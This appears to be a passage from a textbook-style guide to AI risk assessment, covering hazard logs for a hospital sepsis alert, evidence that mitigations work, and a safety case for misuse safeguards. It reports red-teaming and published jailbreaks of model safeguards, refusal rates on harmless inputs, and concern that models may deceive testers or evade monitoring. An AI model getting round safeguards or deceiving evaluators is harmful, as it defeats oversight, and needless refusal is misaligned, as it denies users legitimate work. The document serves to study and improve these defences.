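A *fixed threshold* is a level of risk that nobody may exceed. Risktec, a safety consultancy, lists the limits that hazardous industries generally apply to a person's yearly risk of death. The maximum is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) first used the limit for workers because it was close to the risk that society already tolerated for miners, quarry workers and deep-sea fishers. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) argues that limits for the public should be cautious because the public does not choose the risk.

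A threshold protects each individual, even if many others would gain from exceeding it. Applying one also requires an estimate reliable enough to compare with the limit. Anterola and colleagues show how difficult it is to produce such an estimate for AI. They estimate that public access to the most advanced models would add more than $1 billion a year in damage from cyberattacks, across the full range of global damage figures they consider. If only vetted customers had access, whether the added damage exceeded $1 billion would depend on the assumptions, many of which are the researchers' own judgements.

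*As low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP, requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the safety gained is worth. The organisation must look for further measures and honestly estimate what each would cost. The cost must be *grossly* higher before the organisation may stop because it pays for the measures, while other people usually bear the risk. HSE notes that these people can include other companies' workers and the local community. British regulators apply ALARP to risks between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. Khlaaf and colleagues recommended ALARP for choosing Codex's controls.

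*Comparison with the situation without the system* means asking whether people are safer than before. For example, version A of the sepsis alert flags 160 of the 200 patients with sepsis among 10,000 admissions. Suppose these are a year's figures and that, without the alert, staff treated half of the patients with sepsis in time.

| | Patients | Treated in time without the alert | Treated in time with the alert |
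|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags them | 160 | 80 | 96 |
| The model misses them | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 106 |

The alert passes this test because six more patients receive timely treatment. But patients the model misses are half as likely as before to receive it, because the lack of an alert reassures the nurses. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, the hospital has improved its average while making care worse for that group. Anyone using this criterion should compare results between groups as well as totals.

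For misuse, the fairest baseline is again a world without such systems. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes close to this. Anterola and colleagues report that it compares the help a model gives with biological threats to the help available from the tools of 2021.

*Weighing benefits* allows a greater risk when a system does more good. It requires as much evidence for the benefits as for the harms, and a clear account of who receives each. Patients on a ward both bear the risk of the sepsis alert and benefit from it. A chat assistant benefits its customers and its maker, but when criminals use it for fraud, the victim may be someone who has never used it. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* accepts that safety means giving up some benefits, but adds that society may also want to control risks it considers unfair.

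None of these criteria settles who should decide which risks are acceptable. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and HSE published its guidance on tolerable risk in response. A hospital can follow the same principle by asking patients before it accepts a risk on their behalf.

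### Rare catastrophes

Average harm doesn't distinguish a rare catastrophe from frequent smaller losses. An event that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill 50,000 people has an expected toll of five deaths a year, the same as a machine that kills five people every year. But people will notice the deaths from the machine and can switch it off, while the larger disaster may come without warning and overwhelm every hospital in the region. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount.

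Testing can rarely establish the chance of an accident. After n trials without an accident, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of one in each trial is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that accidents happen in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million uses without an accident. Even that result would be of little help in estimating the risk from attackers, who deliberately search for the rare use that causes harm.

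Jackson and colleagues add that most models cover only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so their totals may be too low. Such a model can help a company choose which danger to tackle first, but it cannot show that the overall risk is below a limit. For that purpose, analysts should use the upper end of their estimates.

The alternative is a *red line*, which prohibits something outright, as treaties do with chemical and biological weapons. With a red line, decision-makers don't have to rely on a probability that nobody knows. But it also rules out any benefits of what it prohibits, and somebody still has to define it precisely enough for an inspector to tell when a company has crossed it.

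### Harms to rights

Harms to rights are difficult to compare with injuries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts both on one scale, whose descriptions cover physical harm, damage to infrastructure, financial loss and intangible harms such as damage to rights. This makes comparison possible, but whoever writes the descriptions has to decide, for example, how much loss of privacy is as bad as a broken leg.

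Ratings of such harms can depend on small differences in wording. Khlaaf and colleagues rated biased code as critical, using the example of an application that misgenders people. Their definition of "critical" mentions discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital, which misgendering is unlikely to do. But they also count infringements of human rights as "direct harm", which belongs in the catastrophic class. Two careful analysts could therefore rate the same case differently. Khlaaf and colleagues also consider whether a harm falls mainly on one group, which the severity class alone does not show.

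It is more honest to rate harms to rights on a separate scale. This scale can cover how many people a harm affects, how seriously it interferes with their rights, and whether they can find out about it and have it put right. Analysts should also check the law before they weigh risks against benefits. If a program that ranks job applicants discriminates unlawfully, the time it saves recruiters cannot make the risk acceptable.

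### Rating the sepsis alert

Before using the Codex matrix for injuries, the analysts define each probability level. A harm is frequent if it happens at least once a month, probable if at least once a year, occasional if at least once in ten years, remote if at least once in a hundred years, and improbable if it happens less often than that. The estimates here are invented.

| Entry in the log | Estimate | Rating | Decision |
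|---|---|---|---|
| M1: No alert taken as reassurance | Three deaths a year among the 30 missed patients whom staff do not treat in time | 1B | Unacceptable |
| Readings out of date, so the model calculates no score | One death in 15 years | 1D | Undesirable, but close to unacceptable |
| H3: Alerts keep staff from a more urgent patient | Two patients a year suffer injuries that take months to heal | 3B | Undesirable |
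| H4: One ethnic group waits longer for treatment | Unknown | None yet | Measure waiting times by group before accepting the risk |
| H5: Outsiders can see a patient's risk score | A few people a year lose privacy, which nobody can restore | Separate scale for rights | Reduce, because limiting who sees the score is cheap |

Even if the true figure for M1 were one death in ten years, 30 times lower than the estimate, the rating would be 1C and the risk would still be unacceptable. The rating for out-of-date readings depends much more on the accuracy of the estimate. If such deaths were twice as common as the analysts think, that risk would be unacceptable too, so they treat it as unacceptable.

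Under OpenAI's rule, an unacceptable risk such as M1 would require the hospital to stop using the alert immediately. But the comparison with the ward before the alert suggests that six fewer patients a year would then receive timely treatment. Management should therefore keep the alert running if it is already in use, while dealing with M1 urgently. If the hospital has not introduced it yet, management should wait until nurses have a reliable way to catch the patients the model misses.

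## Showing that mitigations work

The sepsis alert is already running on the hospital's wards. The most serious risk in its hazard log, M1, is that the model misses a patient with sepsis and a nurse takes the lack of an alert as a good sign. The analysts estimate that this kills three patients a year. Management now has to choose a mitigation, and the analysts have to find out whether it works. A log entry such as "nurses reminded in March" records only that someone made an effort, which is no reason to expect fewer deaths.

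### From the hazard to the evidence

A hazard log has *traceability* if a reader can follow each hazard to its mitigation and test results, and each test back to the hazard it concerns. After the hospital has chosen a mitigation and tried it for six months, the entry for M1 might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Field | Entry for M1 |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H1: A patient with sepsis goes untreated for longer than the hospital's time limit. |
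| Cause | The model misses the patient, and the nurse takes the lack of an alert as reassurance. |
| Rating before mitigation | 1B, unacceptable (three deaths a year) |
| Safety requirement | When a patient's vital signs cross fixed limits, a doctor must examine the patient within 30 minutes, whether or not an alert has appeared. |
| Mitigation | The ward software pages the duty doctor without using the model. If nobody answers within ten minutes, it pages a second doctor. |
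| Is it in place? | Testers entered readings beyond the limits for 300 simulated patients. All 300 pages arrived within a minute. |
| Does it lower the risk? | Reviewers followed up the 20 patients the model missed in six months. Staff treated 10 of them in time, compared with 5 of 20 before. |
| Residual risk | Two deaths a year, still 1B |
| Owner | The medical director |

The owner needs the power to change whatever might fail. The supplier would be a poor owner for this entry, because it has no say in how many doctors work at night.

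Tracing backwards is most useful when something changes. If the hospital replaces its pagers with phones, the project manager can search the log for every entry that depends on a page and ask for those tests to be repeated. Without the link, someone looking for savings might cancel the page to the second doctor and never learn what it was for.

### The order of preference

Engineers prefer mitigations that work even when nobody remembers them. ISO 14971 turns this preference into an order of priority, which the British standards body BSI summarises in *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*. The manufacturer should first try to remove the risk through the design, for example by making a single-use device impossible to reuse. If that is impossible, it adds protection, such as a cover over a live part. It turns to warnings, instructions and training only if protection does not reduce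 the risk enough.

The hospital had an option of each kind for M1.

| Kind of mitigation | Option | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cause by design | Send alerts to a sepsis team that visits patients, so that ward nurses have no screen to be reassured by | The hospital must staff the team day and night. |
| Add protection | Page a doctor when vital signs cross fixed limits | Somebody has to take the readings, and a doctor has to come. |
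| Inform and train | Show "No alert does not rule out sepsis" on the screen, and explain it in training | Each nurse has to remember it on every busy night. |

This hospital cannot staff a sepsis team at night, so it chose the page and added the message.

BSI classes alarms as protective measures, along with covers and barriers. This overrates alarms, because a cover protects even someone who isn't paying attention, whereas an alarm works only if a person notices it, believes it and has time to act. Until analysts have measured how staff respond to an alarm, they should trust it little more than a warning.

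A screenshot of a warning is weak evidence on its own that the warning works, because it shows only that the words are on the screen. A nurse who has seen them 500 times may no longer read them. The statement "A clinician reviews every output" is also weak evidence, because it establishes that somebody could catch a mistake but not how often anybody does. In the X-ray experiment, wrong AI results misled radiologists who were competent reviewers.

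An organisation that relies on a reviewer to catch AI errors should test how well the reviewer does this. It can mix past cases with known AI errors into a normal session's work and count how many of those errors the reviewer catches. The reviewer should have no more time for each case than on an ordinary day, because a reviewer with ten minutes may catch errors they would miss in one minute.

### Two separate questions

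ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify separately that each mitigation is in place and that it is effective, and to record both results in the risk management file. For example, if the mitigation is paging the duty doctor, the page may arrive promptly but do no good because the doctor is operating. Even if a trial shows that pages save lives, one ward may still be running old software that never sends them.

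| Evidence | Is the mitigation in place? | Does it lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of settings, software versions and staff rotas | Yes, on the day of the inspection | No |
| Tests in simulated use, such as a mock ward where a patient worsens without an alert | Yes, for the equipment under test | Partly, because staff know that someone is watching |
| Red-teaming of the mitigation | It can reveal gaps | Yes, for deliberate misuse by people no more able than the testers |
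| Trials that compare wards with and without the mitigation | Only if the researchers check | Yes, and this is usually the strongest evidence |
| Field data, such as treatment times and incident reports | Yes, over time | Partly, because other things on the ward change too |

The 300 successful pages are good evidence that the software works, although they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. They don't show whether doctors come when paged. A mock ward can show whether doctors understand the page and know where to go, but not whether they will leave another patient at four in the morning. In *ISO 14971:2019*, a forum discussion among regulatory specialists, Vincins similarly says that manufacturers should use complaints and field experience to confirm that safety information works, because usability tests take place in a controlled setting.

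The six-month result is closer to what the hospital needs to know, but it rests on 20 patients. The true share of missed patients whom staff now treat in time could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. In a year with 40 missed patients, that would be 11 to 29 timely treatments, compared with 10 before, so the page may have helped a great deal or hardly at all. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the page from that of a new group of doctors who started in the same month. Introducing the page on one ward after another, in random order, would help separate the two.

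The reviewers also have to find the missed patients, including those nobody diagnosed with sepsis. They should therefore read the records of patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly.

Even if the page works as well as the trial suggests, two deaths a year is still an unacceptable risk on the hospital's matrix. According to BSI, a manufacturer in this position looks for further mitigations, and if none is practicable, it may weigh the device's benefits against the residual risk. If they do not outweigh it, the manufacturer has to change the device or restrict its intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. If that fails too, it must abandon the development.

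A ward with both the sepsis alert and the page should be compared with a ward that has only the page, because the page does not use the model and the hospital could keep it with the alert switched off. Staff now treat 116 patients in time (96 with an alert and 20 without), up from 100 before the hospital had the alert. But if a ward with only the page would treat 120 in time, the alert does more harm than good.

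### A second check on the alerts

BSI adds that manufacturers must check whether a mitigation creates new risks or affects other ones. The page interrupts doctors, which worsens H3, the hazard that staff are busy with alerts while a more urgent patient waits. The model's 980 false alerts already contribute to this hazard.

Suppose the supplier offers a second program to reduce false alerts. It compares each alert with the patient's latest laboratory results and, if the alert looks false, keeps it from reaching the ward screen. In a test on past records, this check removes half of the false alerts and 8 of the 160 true ones.

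| | No second check | Second check, staff respond as before | Second check, staff respond more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 160 | 152 | 152 |
| False alerts | 980 | 490 | 490 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on in time | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Timely responses to sepsis | 96 | 91 | 122 |

If staff trust the remaining alerts more and act in time on 80% of them, about 122 patients benefit instead of 96. If staff respond at the same rate as before, five fewer patients get a timely response. To help as many patients as before the check was added, staff must act in time on about 63% of the remaining alerts (96 ÷ 152 = 0.63). Past records cannot show what the new response rate will be, just as they could not for versions A and B of the model.

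The hospital therefore has to measure the response rate in use. To have a four in five chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80%, it needs roughly 80 true alerts with the check and 80 without. The hospital produces about 160 true alerts a year, so a trial that gives the check to half the wards would take about a year. The hospital should start counting after the first few weeks, when the novelty has worn off, and it should count treatments rather than clicks, because M2 (alert counts used to rank staff) can distort the clicks.

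The check also introduces a new danger, because for eight patients a year the second program hides a correct alert from the model. The nurse sees an empty screen, as in M1, so the number of patients with sepsis and no alert rises from 40 to 48. The analysts enter this in the log as a new cause of H1, with its own requirements. One requirement could be that the second program lets through any alert for a patient with no recent laboratory results. The analysts should also find out whether most of the eight patients belong to one group, such as elderly people whose blood results look normal early in an infection.

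### A safety case for misuse safeguards

The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot count the attacks its safeguards prevent, because people who give up leave little trace. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could still use evidence to argue that its safeguards are good enough. The model in the example could help someone cause large-scale harm, so the developer cannot use the inability argument.

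The top claim is that, with its safeguards, the assistant does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, which the developer could measure in deaths or dollars a year. Three further claims support it:

- The assistant could exceed that amount only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk along that route stays below the threshold.
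- The developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The safeguards include training the model to refuse, automatic screening of requests and answers, identity checks, and bans for users who keep making suspicious requests. The developer also pays people to report weaknesses and updates its defences every day.

To estimate how much effort a misuser would need, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each tester relating hours of effort to requests fulfilled. Banning testers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have lost their account and adds the delay that a ban would cause.

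The developer then turns hours into risk:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The average covers people who differ in how long they are willing to keep trying, and safeguards lower it by using up their time. Someone who needs r answers and can use Q of them a day needs r/Q days with an unprotected assistant. With safeguards, they need r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time estimated from the red team's curves. So p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), where p_pre and p_post are the chances of success within a given time without and with safeguards. The developer then subtracts the harm that would happen if the assistant did not exist.

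In an invented example, ten people a year make an attempt, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Five give up after 30 days, three after 90, one after 170 and one after 200. Anyone who lasts long enough has a 10% chance of success.

| | Days needed | People who last that long | Expected harm per year | Harm the assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 190 | 1 | $100 million | None |
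| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 5 | $500 million | $400 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 + 100 = 160 | 2 | $200 million | $100 million |

With a threshold of $150 million, the developer could release the assistant. But suppose someone publishes a way around the safeguards that cuts the extra time from 100 days to 20. An attempt then takes 80 days, five people persist that long, and the safeguards have no effect.

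The argument therefore depends on what the developer does after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses in the safeguards, including ones that other people have found. If the estimated risk is heading for the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. The risk took three months to cross the threshold because people still needed time to carry out their attempts, so responding within a month was soon enough. They call the one-month limit arbitrary, and it would be far too long for harms that someone could cause in a few days, which they leave as an open problem.

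Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the calculation and acknowledge that some are false, though they think a developer can choose conservative values. The least plausible assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, because an assistant that makes a difficult project look feasible may tempt people who would never have started. The calculation also assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, but the assistant might help someone keep going.

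The data on persistence are a bigger problem in practice. Very few people try to cause mass harm, so experts have to guess how long they would keep trying. In the example above, if the person who gives up after 170 days gave up after 150 instead, the estimated harm added by the assistant with safeguards would fall from $100 million to zero.

Restricting the calculation to novices needs separate evidence, because a well-funded group could have more patience and skill than the calculation allows for. The claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use also needs evidence. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models did not appear able to deceive testers reliably. A developer writing a safety case now would have to test that again, because the UK AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that newer systems are harder to monitor.

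### Evidence from real safeguards

Some developers have published results that could go into such a case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A program that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate program that uses more. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system, and none found one technique that drew out answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

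The burden on ordinary users was small. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier generation, which also added 23% to the computing required. The new design needs less than a fortieth of the computing of an intermediate version that Cunningham and colleagues built.

Nobody in the organised red-teaming of an intermediate version got full answers to every question either. Experts outside the programme then found general ways to bypass it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A result such as "nobody succeeded in 1,700 hours" therefore depends partly on who the testers were, and a safety case should describe them as carefully as it describes the safeguard.

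In products on the market, cautious settings can disrupt legitimate use much more. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. The software sent blocked questions to a less capable model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

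Anthropic retrained the screening program in August. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, though virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic adds that the program still generally catches harmful content but gives no figure for how much it misses, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update may have weakened protection.

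The same model is a real example of reaction time. Days after the release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round the safeguards against cyberattacks, and on 12 June it restricted foreigners' access to the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. By then it had trained a new screening program that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

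That was quicker than the month in the example safety case, though a government order forced the suspension. The 99% is good evidence that the company closed one gap, but weak evidence about gaps nobody has reported. Anthropic also found that much weaker models could identify the same software flaws, so the technique gave attackers little new capability. It and other companies have proposed rating such discoveries by how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how little effort an attack then takes and how easily people can obtain them. Analysts could use the same four criteria to decide whether a new report should change a rating in their log.

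Outside testers have found general ways round the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the report also says that experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, puts the time needed at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The safeguards of more capable models were not reliably harder to get round, so a developer cannot assume that greater capability will make its next model safer.

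Protection also varies between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that someone refused by one model could look for another that will help. A company can make a sound safety case for its own product and still prevent little harm if a competitor's assistant is easy to misuse.

Refusal counts can make a mitigation look better or worse than it is. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening genetic sequences, some of which encoded toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to process 76% of the toxin sequences and 7% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the toxin sequences (83%) but more than five times as many of the harmless ones (38%). According to the paper, a refusal also does not show that a model recognised a danger. Counting refusals as correct detections changed the measured detection rate by a factor of about ten. Readers of a safety case should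 therefore check how refusals were counted in any detection rate it reports.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses of general-purpose systems, and wide differences in how much developers disclose. A developer that cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient can hold the model back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in November 2026, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up.

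### How a safety case can mislead

The people who write a safety case usually want to release the system. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for evidence to support it, whereas hazard analysts start from an injury and look for ways it could happen. The risk of bias is greatest where the evidence is opinion. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the argument relies on expert judgement at seven points, and a developer could choose experts who tend to share its views.

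One protection is to write down, before any test, which result would prove a claim wrong. The hospital could have decided in advance to replace the page if staff treated fewer than 12 of the 20 missed patients in time. It would then have had to replace the page after a result of 10, even though that result is easy to present as a doubling. Incentives also help, as in the example safety case, where the red team owns no shares in the company and earns more if it defeats the safeguards.

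Sound evidence can also concern a different hazard from the one being claimed. The 300 pages that arrived on time support a claim about software, but a hurried author might cite them as proof that missed patients get treatment. Similarly, a developer's months of work on defences against biological misuse show nothing about fraud. The gap between five hours and ten minutes in the institute's tests indicates how large such a mistake could be.

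The third fault is to count several safeguards as independent when one cause can defeat them all. The sepsis alert has three safeguards: the model, the "not assessed" label for old readings, and the page to the doctor. All three depend on the vital signs that nurses enter. If a hurried nurse retypes the last normal readings, the model calculates a low risk, the label disappears and no page goes out.

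As with the radiologists, multiplying the failure rates of such layers can make the protection look far stronger than it is. Anthropic argues that its layers are individually imperfect but together make misuse very difficult. That is plausible, but its account of the June incident includes no test of how often the layers fail together. Cunningham and colleagues provide better evidence. They tested a program that reads the model's internal activity alongside one that reads the text, and found that the pair could protect better than either alone.

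Defenders of safety cases reply that these are faults of bad arguments, and that writing an argument down makes those faults easier to find. A developer without a safety case still assumes that its testers are good enough and that its safeguards fail independently, but nobody outside the company can see those assumptions. Clymer and colleagues defend their calculation similarly, arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none and that cautious estimates can allow for some of the uncertainty. They concede that too much caution leads to false alarms and needless burdens on companies.

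The reply is convincing if critics can read the whole case and have time to attack it. It is less convincing when a company publishes only the conclusion, because a figure such as "$100 million a year" then looks like a measurement. Readers who have the calculation can change one doubtful assumption at a time, such as how many days a determined person would keep trying, and see whether the system still falls below the threshold.

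## Checking the analysis and keeping it current

A second team analysing the sepsis alert from scratch would write a different hazard log. An experiment with two hospital teams suggests the two logs might share only about a third of their entries. A reviewer therefore has to judge what an analysis has missed as well as whether its entries are right. The hospital also has to reopen the analysis when the alert or the ward changes, because the log describes only the system as it was when the team studied it.

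### Two teams, one process

In a 2009 experiment by Nada Shebl, Bryony Dean Franklin and Nick Barber, two teams from the same English hospital trust each carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the results.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
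| Failures | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Total risk score | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were the most serious. Some of the differences may be real, because the staff came from two hospitals that may work differently. But two managers, each relying on only one of these analyses, would have spent the safety budget on largely different things.

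The risk scores differ so much partly because of how FMEA calculates them. A team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for probability and for how hard it would be to notice, then multiplies the three scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, call this mathematically flawed, because a severity of 8 ranks above a severity of 4 but is not twice as severe. In that order, scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both give a product of 192, but raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second to 216.

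People disagree within a team too. At a British radiotherapy centre, a facilitator listed 34 possible failures and asked each member of staff to score them alone. For 17 of them, the scores for severity, probability or detection differed by more than five points out of ten, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. The staff then met, agreed on a single set of scores, removed two failures and added four. The agreed scores alone do not show how much the staff had disagreed.

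### Comparing the analysis with real incidents

Shebl and colleagues also checked the antibiotic analyses against three years of the trust's incident reports. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most commonly reported failure.

For each control action, an STPA analyst first asks what happens if nobody gives it, so using STPA would probably have revealed the omitted doses, though this is easy to see in hindsight. A simpler remedy would have been to read the incident reports before the first meeting, since the trust already had them.

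The teams' probability estimates did not match the reports either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The reports do not reliably measure the true rate, because busy staff leave many errors unreported. But a team whose estimate differs from the local records by a factor of twelve should be able to explain why.

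### What both teams missed

The overlap between two lists gives a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Team 2 found 17 of Team 1's 50 failures, or 34%. If Team 2 was equally good at finding all the others, its own 50 failures are 34% of the total:

50 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 147 failures in all

Together the teams found 50 + 50 − 17 = 83, so about 64 would still be missing.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, but failures are harder to tell apart than fish. If the teams described the same failure in two different ways, the true overlap is larger and fewer failures are missing than calculated. If some failures are obvious and others are hard to imagine, both teams will find the obvious ones, and the calculation will underestimate how many remain. Both teams overlooked omitted doses, which suggests that this second error is a real risk.

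No experiment can measure what share of all hazards a method finds, because nobody has the full list. Researchers can compare one list of hazards with another, or with past accidents. But a new system has had few accidents, and the worst ones may not have happened yet.

A second full analysis also takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an estimate by Franklin, Shebl and Barber that a typical hospital FMEA takes eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 hours in total. A hospital that cannot spare that time twice can ask a second group to analyse only the most serious hazard. For the sepsis alert, that would be H1, in which a patient with sepsis goes untreated for too long. If the second group finds many causes missing from the log, the rest of the log probably has similar gaps.

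### Comparing STPA with older methods

The disagreement between teams also makes it hard to test Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more than the older methods. In the antibiotic experiment, both teams used FMEA, and each found about 33 failures that the other missed. So if a study compared one STPA team with one FMEA team, and the STPA team found 33 hazards that the other missed, nobody could tell whether the method or the people made the difference.

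A fair comparison would assign several teams at random to each method and give every team the same information and hours. The people who matched up the findings would not know which method produced each one. They would also have to judge which findings were worth acting on, because a longer list may just be more repetitive.

A pilot at Google compared the findings of an STPA analysis with past incidents. Falzone and Thomas published it in 2021, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) summarises it. Two engineers worked part-time for five months, applying STPA to the reliability of one service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google now teaches STPA to its engineers and reports increasing success in finding problems before they cause outages.

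Four major incidents is a good result for less than a year of one person's work. But Google made this judgement in hindsight, and it concerned service interruptions rather than injuries. No other team examined the same service with an older method, so the pilot is a reason to try STPA but does not show that FMEA would have missed the same defects. On present evidence, an organisation that already uses one method competently will probably find more by adding people with different experience than by changing the method.

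### Analyses drafted by language models

Hazard analysis is slow and repetitive, so many researchers have tried to use language models for some of it. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on such attempts. They conclude that models quickly produce useful suggestions but also miss rare hazards, repeat themselves and propose weak mitigations. Many of the papers used published examples, which a model may have seen in training, so the results may not hold for a new device whose documents are confidential.

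For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from car industry projects instead of using published examples. All concerned one fault, in which the car drives forward without the driver asking it to. They tested nine models on 1,000 of these cases. Each model received a description of the situation, such as the road, the weather and the speed of the vehicles. It had to describe the accident that could follow, identify who was at risk, and rate severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the hazard's safety class under the car industry's standard.

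The models nearly always identified the people at risk but were much worse at explaining how the accident would happen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best score for matching the experts' account of the causes was only 0.200. Wu and colleagues call the models' hazard descriptions often plausible, but the models tended to leave out a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility, details that determine whether a driver can still avoid a crash.

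The models often assigned the wrong final safety class. Wu and colleagues measured this with *macro-F1*, which is high only if a model finds most of the cases in each class and puts few other cases in it. It gives every class equal weight, so a rare but dangerous class counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1, and the best model scored 0.261. A short set of fixed rules, one of which treated any accident with a pedestrian or cyclist as the most severe, scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

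Asking the models to write out their reasoning before answering made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The table covers hazards that the experts placed in a safety class but the models classified as needing only ordinary quality control.

| | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All hazards in a safety class | 14.9% dismissed | 41.0% dismissed |
| Hazards in class C, the highest in the dataset | 10.8% dismissed | 39.2% dismissed |

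One model's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 53.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. But if a dataset contains many minor hazards, a model can become more accurate by dismissing more hazards, including some that could kill people. Anyone buying an AI tool for rating risks should therefore ask how many serious hazards it dismisses, as well as how often it is right.

The study covers a single fault in a single industry, and newer models may do better. The expert answers also involve judgement, although two engineers who checked them separately agreed on about 90%. The engineers agreed far more than the antibiotic teams did, probably because they had trained together on the rating rules and were checking existing answers, whereas the antibiotic teams had to produce their own.

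### Analysing the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can contribute to an accident, for instance by inventing a safety standard that an engineer then relies on. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to one such tool, which they had built. Ordinary software creates an empty entry for every controller, control action and type of unsafe action, and a language model fills the entries in. This prevents the model from skipping an entry, but it can still fill one in badly.

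The hazards Tetteh and colleagues found would apply to most such tools. Users may have kept no record of what they asked the model, or may mix results from two versions of it without noticing. Someone may have tampered with the description of the system to steer the result, or may email a report before anyone has dealt with its errors. The researchers turned their findings into 29 rules, 21 on how to write the analysis and eight on how to run the tool.

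They then had language models analyse the tool, and searched the text for signs of each rule.

| Models | Rules on writing the analysis | Rules on running the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 of 21 | 3 of 8 |

Tetteh and colleagues take this as evidence that a capable model can derive the rules from the tool's design. But the models' instructions already contained all 29 rules, so the stronger pair may have partly repeated what it had been given. When Tetteh and colleagues removed the rules from the instructions, the weaker pair covered six of the eight rules on running the tool, more than it had covered when the rules were included.

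That last result contradicted an earlier run, in which the models had covered all eight rules only with the most complete instructions. When Tetteh and colleagues repeated the experiment under fixed settings, the pattern disappeared. They then ran it twice more with different random seeds, and across the three runs most of the differences between sets of instructions were no larger than chance variation. An analyst who gets a convincing list from one run of a model should run the model again before relying on the list.

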